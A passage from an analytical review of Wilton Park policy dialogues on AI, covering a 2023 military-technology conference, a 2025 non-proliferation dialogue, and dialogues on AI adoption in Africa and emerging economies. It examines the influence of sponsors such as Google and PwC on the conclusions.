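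The other approach dominates Wilton Park's *The Future War, Strategy and Technology Conference*, the report of a meeting held from 9 to 11 October 2023 (WP3219). About 80 politicians, officers, analysts and company staff from democratic countries attended, and the conclusions came mainly from eight working groups that met for more than six hours. Wilton Park organised the conference with the Alphen Group, a network of defence strategists. NATO provided major funding, and four companies sponsored the conference, including Anduril Industries, which makes autonomous weapons.

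Participants at the conference identified AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, as the two technologies that would change war most. They expected both to mainly assist soldiers until 2035. After that, systems such as drone swarms were likely to become increasingly autonomous, which could eventually lead to "hyperwar", in which AI leads the fighting and human commanders decide very little. Participants doubted that governments were ready, because commercial companies develop the technology and understand it much better than the officials who buy it.

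The published proceedings contain conflicting views on what to do. They quote a call, supported by Elon Musk, for AI laboratories to pause, and ask why nobody is stopping "what might be a mad rush to oblivion". But they also argue that nobody can uninvent AI, that China and Russia will exploit it without ethical qualms, and that NATO must therefore avoid "the tech paralysis of ethical analysis". In the same document, Wilton Park records a more cautious view, that military action by democracies needs ethical limits to be legitimate.

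The argument for keeping up has force, since a country that holds back alone may lose its ability to deter an attack. But each side can use it to justify going faster, which produces the "mad rush". The conference's conclusions mostly concern procurement, training and closer partnership with industry, with little on limits that rivals might accept together. Closer partnership would also suit the sponsors, but this does not show that they shaped the conclusions, which NATO's needs are enough to explain.

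The report's link with the AI Safety Summit is misleading. It presents a passage from the Bletchley Declaration as the conference's "core message", and the proceedings end with another. Governments issued the declaration on 1 November, three weeks after the conference ended, so the drafters must have added both passages later. The passages are therefore not evidence that the conference contributed to the summit. The final one is also a strange ending for a document about winning an arms race against China, because it calls for broad international collaboration and help for developing countries, and China signed the declaration.

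### Technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction

A dialogue from 2 to 4 June 2025 (WP3612) was closer to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. Wilton Park held it in partnership with Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry. Canada was then president of the Global Partnership, a G7-led group of 31 members that funds work to stop the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation specialists met people who work on AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing.

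In *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), Wilton Park's account of the discussion, Christina McAllister writes that many scientists and small companies do not realise their inventions could help someone acquire such weapons or help prevent it. The leading AI companies invest in safeguards for their models, but start-ups may know less about the vulnerabilities. Governments therefore cannot deal only with the largest companies, and participants suggested reaching smaller ones through business networks, investors and training for young developers.

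Finding the vulnerabilities is risky. In ordinary cyber security, organisers can invite outsiders to an open event to look for flaws. If a flaw could help someone build a weapon, such an event might spread dangerous knowledge. Participants preferred specialised testing under controlled conditions. They recognised a similar difficulty in asking universities to assess what governments need. Academics can avoid the secrecy rules that restrict officials, but they would have to take care not to publish anything dangerous.

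The main principle to emerge was "verify then trust", a reversal of the arms control maxim "trust but verify". Governments would check the reliability of data, technologies and behaviour before assuming that anyone was following the rules. The report does not explain how they would do this for an AI model, whose owner may not want it inspected and whose behaviour can change with each new version.

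Participants also proposed a two-level system for assessing risk. At the first level, the Global Partnership would decide which technologies and threats to focus on. At the second, it would work with companies on their own risk assessments, and with regional and international organisations to spread the method. Regular scanning for new developments would keep both levels up to date. This could help poorer countries in particular, since many have limited staff and have taken little part in the discussion.

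The conclusions on AI are brief. Participants wanted more attention to AI safety and less to models alone, and proposed evaluating and monitoring models to prevent misuse. They also thought AI could help defend against outbreaks and attacks by detecting them early and speeding up the development of vaccines and antidotes.

The report describes AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, as "designed to compel companies to share information with government". This overstates their powers, since in June 2025 the British and American institutes relied on voluntary agreements with the companies. A system that requires verification before trust would need either stronger legal powers or companies willing to keep cooperating when the results were inconvenient. The participants did not say which they had in mind.

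## Dialogues on AI in Africa and other emerging economies

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit, the UK also announced an £80 million collaboration on AI for developing countries. The UK would pay £38 million, and its partners included Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists the goals, which included at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities, help for at least ten countries to write AI rules, and AI that is useful to speakers of 46 African languages. Ministers also wanted five or more African countries to become "globally influential in the worldwide conversation on AI".

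Wilton Park has since held two dialogues that serve this policy, one on Africa in December 2024 and one on emerging economies more widely in May 2026. The FCDO and Google were partners in both.

### What became of the money

The British money goes to Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), which the FCDO funds jointly with Canada's International Development Research Centre. AI4D began in 2020 with Canadian and Swedish funding. The UK joined for a second phase in 2024, and the programme expanded into Asia. The FCDO's annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), reports that by April 2025 the UK's commitment, which runs until March 2029, had grown to £53 million of the programme's £63.6 million. By then AI4D had set up 12 laboratories in 11 African countries, and its grant holders had contributed to the AI strategies of six countries and the African Union.

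The FCDO scored the programme A+ for its first year. But it had set no targets for outcomes, so the score mostly reflects activity, such as publications, events and new laboratories. According to the review, 1,100 people benefited from AI4D's innovations that year, all through projects from the earlier phase.

The aid budget has since shrunk, and the government is cutting it from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Bond (2025), a network of British development organisations, calculates that the FCDO's programme budget will fall from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28. AI4D seems to have survived so far, but it is unclear how secure it is. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one budget line for digital work in the FCDO's allocations for the next three years, worth £70 million, and could not establish whether AI4D's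 funding comes out of it. Digital technology is also not among the three spending priorities the FCDO named in July 2026. A newer FCDO programme, *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*, will run only three to five projects.

With less aid to spend, the FCDO has more reason to work with companies. In October 2025 it put £1 million into an alliance that will test which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* describes this as part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Google had publicly welcomed the 2023 announcement. Google was therefore an obvious partner for the Wilton Park dialogues, but it also sells the cloud computing and AI services that they encouraged governments to adopt.

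### Africa, December 2024

The first dialogue (WP3458) ran from 2 to 4 December 2024 at Wiston House. The African Leadership University and the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which receives AI4D funding, helped to convene it. Wilton Park's *Successfully Harnessing AI in Africa* (2025) describes discussions among African and international officials, researchers, companies and campaigners about how AI could improve health, farming and public services.

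The most detailed example was an AI model that answers questions from expectant mothers in Kenya. Its developers trained it on two million real queries, and it answers more than 12,000 questions a day with 90% accuracy. Staff take over when a question concerns a serious condition or a mother reports that the answer was not good enough. At that volume, 90% accuracy could mean about 1,200 wrong answers a day, and a mother cannot report an error she does not recognise. The service could still save lives, because many women may otherwise get worse advice or none, but the report contains no comparison that would show whether it does.

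Three governments described their own experience:

- Rwanda used chatbots in healthcare and drones for medical deliveries, and wanted AI to add six percentage points to GDP. A shortage of data was holding it back.
- South Africa was drafting a national policy and had worked with universities on a chatbot for government services. It worried about job losses.
- The UK sorted possible uses by how complex the work was and how closely it involved citizens. Renewing a vehicle permit is simple and impersonal, while teaching is neither. Chatbots and document processing had raised productivity by 5–10%, but chatbots also invented answers, so the government was more cautious with complex, citizen-facing work.

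Participants identified three main obstacles. First, African countries need more data centres, cloud services and internet access. Second, they lack people who can build and use AI, so participants wanted it taught at every level from primary school upwards, with special programmes for women, rural people and people with disabilities. Third, developers cannot easily make locally useful models without African data, much of which governments hold. Participants wanted governments to publish more of it, protect personal information and agree common rules so that data could cross borders. They proposed a continental data protection authority to coordinate this.

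On safety, participants suggested a global AI safety summit in Africa, an African charter on ethical AI and a bigger African role in setting global standards. They also urged companies "like Google" to open up their safety tools. The final list of priority actions includes fewer of these proposals. It has an African framework for ethical AI but not the summit, and it puts Google in charge of drafting a blueprint for national training plans.

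Google published an AI training blueprint for African governments on 19 November 2025 (Akintaro, 2025, *Google unveils AI Skilling Blueprint for African governments*). Google's announcement, *A New Blueprint to empower Africa's next generation of AI builders*, says that the company commissioned the work from Nextrade Group, a consultancy, and backed it with $7.5 million for African organisations that teach AI skills. The announcement does not mention Wilton Park, but Nextrade's founder and head, Kati Suominen, was the rapporteur at the 2024 dialogue. Her report recommended a blueprint under Google's leadership, and Google hired Nextrade to write one within a year.

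Wilton Park should have chosen a rapporteur with no commercial relationship with a partner, particularly as the report is the only detailed public account of the meeting. Participants may well have asked for the blueprint, and Africa's shortage of skills is real. The report also discloses Suominen's position at Nextrade and the fact that Google had paid the firm for an earlier policy blueprint, which Google presented on the opening day.

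### Emerging economies, May 2026

The second dialogue, "Harnessing and adopting AI: opportunities for governments across emerging economies" (WP3743), ran from 11 to 13 May 2026. Cargill wrote in *Trust, Technology and Global Partnerships*, the chief executive's May newsletter, that participants came from 17 countries in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. The focus had narrowed from AI in a whole economy to AI in government.

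The case for acting quickly relied on "leapfrogging". Emerging markets were often faster than rich countries to take up mobile phones, and Google's *AI Works for Governments* argues that AI offers a similar chance because rich countries have to modernise old, custom-built software, while poorer ones can build AI systems from scratch. Wilton Park's event page, *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), makes the same argument.

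The comparison with phones is only partly right. Countries can build mobile networks without landlines, but an AI system that checks benefit claims needs accurate records of who is entitled to what. *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), Wilton Park's report on the dialogue, is more careful than the advertisement. Its account of the first session says that some countries may leapfrog if they can overcome fragmented data, weak infrastructure, skills shortages and poor coordination, and it recommends putting data in order before using AI in sensitive services. Countries would therefore still need much of the slow modernisation that leapfrogging is supposed to avoid.

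The economic case came from *AI works for governments* (2025), a study that Google commissioned from the consultancy PwC. It estimates that widespread use of AI in the public sector could by 2035 raise GDP by up to 4% and cut government deficits by up to 22%, compared with a future without it. PwC modelled five countries and projected the 22% reduction for Mexico, but 5% or less for Brazil and Nigeria.

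PwC's figures also rest on the assumption that AI makes public administration more productive. PwC used a model of how industries buy from one another to calculate how that gain would affect the rest of the economy, so the results can't show whether the gain will occur. As a check, PwC took estimates of AI's effect on whole economies, mostly from the bank Goldman Sachs, and scaled them by government spending as a share of GDP. This gave an average gain of 1.82% across 21 countries, but only 0.6% for Nigeria. Under this method, countries whose governments spend little relative to GDP gain little, which is a problem for an argument aimed at states with few resources.

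### Frontier models and ordinary uses

Participants distinguished between developing frontier AI and adopting AI effectively. A country can benefit from AI without building the most capable models. Most would do better to focus on areas where they have something distinctive to offer, such as local languages, farming or health, than to compete at every stage from chips to applications. Smaller models that run locally might also be cheaper, use less energy and make governments less dependent on foreign suppliers.

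This is sensible advice for a finance ministry, and it avoids a race that few of these countries could win. But a government that never trains a model can still be harmed by frontier AI through fraud, disinformation or a cyber attack. The event page listed cyber threats among the risks for discussion, along with exclusion, reduced accountability, critical failures and loss of privacy. The report mentions cybersecurity only as a subject for staff training.

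The other risks are discussed in much more detail. Participants were concerned about mass surveillance, discrimination and systems that officials introduce without telling the public. Citizens may have no way to challenge a decision, and AI may work badly for people with disabilities or speakers of languages with little digital text. Civil servants were already using "shadow AI", tools their employers had not approved. Because a government using AI is exercising state power, participants thought it should meet a higher standard than a private company.

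A forthcoming study supported their concern. It had given 135 countries an average score of 35 out of 100 for responsible AI, with government use the weakest area. The report does not name the study, but it is probably the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which AI4D supports and the FCDO expected in mid-2026.

In the first session, participants observed that failing to adopt AI "also carries risks" as public services become more overstretched. The highlights at the front of the report make the much stronger claim that the risk of non-adoption "is comparable to the risks of deployment". The report gives no evidence for this, and how the risks compare must depend on the use. People would lose some time if a chatbot that renews permits were delayed, while a faulty system for detecting welfare fraud could take away a family's income.

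### The recommendations and the study of trust

The report contains more than 100 recommendations, many of them overlapping. Several would bind governments. Participants wanted enforceable rules for high-risk uses, public disclosure of where the state uses AI, independent evaluation, and a right of appeal in areas such as benefits, healthcare, immigration and tax. They also wanted every trial to have a way to expand or close, because many governments run pilot projects that lead to nothing further.

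The report begins with four priority actions: a "trust playbook" on earning and keeping public confidence, a shared collection of successes and failures, training for officials in AI governance and procurement, and new ways to pay for infrastructure. None would create a right of appeal or a binding rule. The summary of the childhood dialogue similarly dropped binding regulation.

In the newsletter, Cargill promised "a new study in how to promote trust" in AI and in its use by governments as a major follow-up, but did not say who would pay for it or carry it out. The report, published in September, recommends surveys of public opinion but does not mention the study. Participants had argued that trust should result from accountability and good services, not from a communications exercise. Cargill's wording is slightly worrying because a study of how to promote trust could help governments reassure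 people about systems that do not deserve their trust. A better study would also examine when people are right to be suspicious.

### How much influence Google had

Google's influence is clearest in the discussion's framework. Google's *AI Sprinters*, a policy paper for emerging markets, recommends four "game changers", the first being a cloud-first policy for every government. PwC built its study on that framework. Wilton Park's report then recommends four "enablers" that are essentially the same as Google's: putting cloud computing first, training people in AI across the country, updating data systems and regulating according to risk. It also adopts PwC's division of countries into four levels of readiness. Google profits if governments choose cloud computing, though it may be the right choice for a government that cannot afford its own data centres.

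The rapporteur at both dialogues came from PwC, which Google had paid to write the study presented there. Timothy Persons, the rapporteur in 2026, was an AI leader and equity partner at PwC from 2023 to 2026 and then founded an advisory firm, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Timothy Persons*. Persons was well qualified, having been chief scientist at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and the author of its framework for holding AI to account. There is no evidence that Persons worked on the Google study, but the 2026 report relies on it throughout and does not mention Persons's time at PwC.

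A Google employee and a member of Wilton Park's staff also collaborated on the report. Their work could have ranged from checking facts to rewriting conclusions. Persons claims "full editorial responsibility" and authorship of all the analysis, and discloses that AI tools helped draft some sections and design the highlights page. This disclosure is welcome but would be more useful if it identified those sections.

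The editing is a more obvious problem than the use of AI. The 2024 and 2026 reports both feature the quotation "Governments can lead by example to promote AI use", and the 2026 passage on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, closely follows the one from 2024. Speakers may have repeated themselves, but it seems more likely that someone reused old text. That makes the 2026 report a weaker record of what people said that May.

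Nevertheless, it includes criticism of companies like Google, which Google evidently did not prevent. Participants warned about corporate concentration and dependence on a single supplier. They advised governments to use several cloud providers, consider open-source software, check whether a supplier may train models on their data, and negotiate exit terms before signing. The 2024 participants had gone further and urged African governments to develop their own solutions instead of adopting foreign ones. Google influenced the starting point, which was that governments should adopt AI quickly and needed advice on how.

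### A say in the rules

Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published by the research organisation GovAI shortly before the 2023 summit, considers whether rich countries should invite developing ones to their talks on governing AI. One practical reason not to is that small groups agree more easily. Another is that only a few countries host the leading developers, so an agreement among them might deal with most of the risk. Other countries can adopt the rules later, as many did with the EU's data protection law.

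Adan thinks policymakers underrate the arguments for including developing countries in AI governance. AI capabilities spread, so a single country that fails to control a dangerous tool, such as software useful for designing biological weapons, could eventually endanger everyone. Countries are more likely to support rules that they helped to write. Adan cites two failed treaties, on investment and on counterfeit goods, that rich countries negotiated largely among themselves. Excluding developing countries also wastes their expertise and leaves an opening for China, which has been building its own ties with them. Adan also makes a moral argument, that these countries will live with the effects of AI products and the rules that govern them.

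The argument from efficiency hardly applies to Wilton Park, where nobody has to agree on a text, so its dialogues could include many countries without making consensus much harder. But the 17 countries discussed how to buy, use and supervise AI in their own public services, not what developers should have to prove before releasing a frontier model or who should be able to stop them. Adan's case for early inclusion depends on countries being present while others are still writing those rules, and a meeting about adoption does not achieve that.

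Procurement gives emerging economies some leverage over AI suppliers. A small country cannot dictate terms to Google, but participants proposed that neighbouring states pool their demand for computing power and negotiate together. They could then regulate suppliers through contracts, by insisting on safety tests, access to data and a right to leave. Participants also wanted emerging economies to set the agenda in their partnerships with companies and donors. The partners in these two dialogues were the FCDO and Google, and the agenda was mainly AI adoption.
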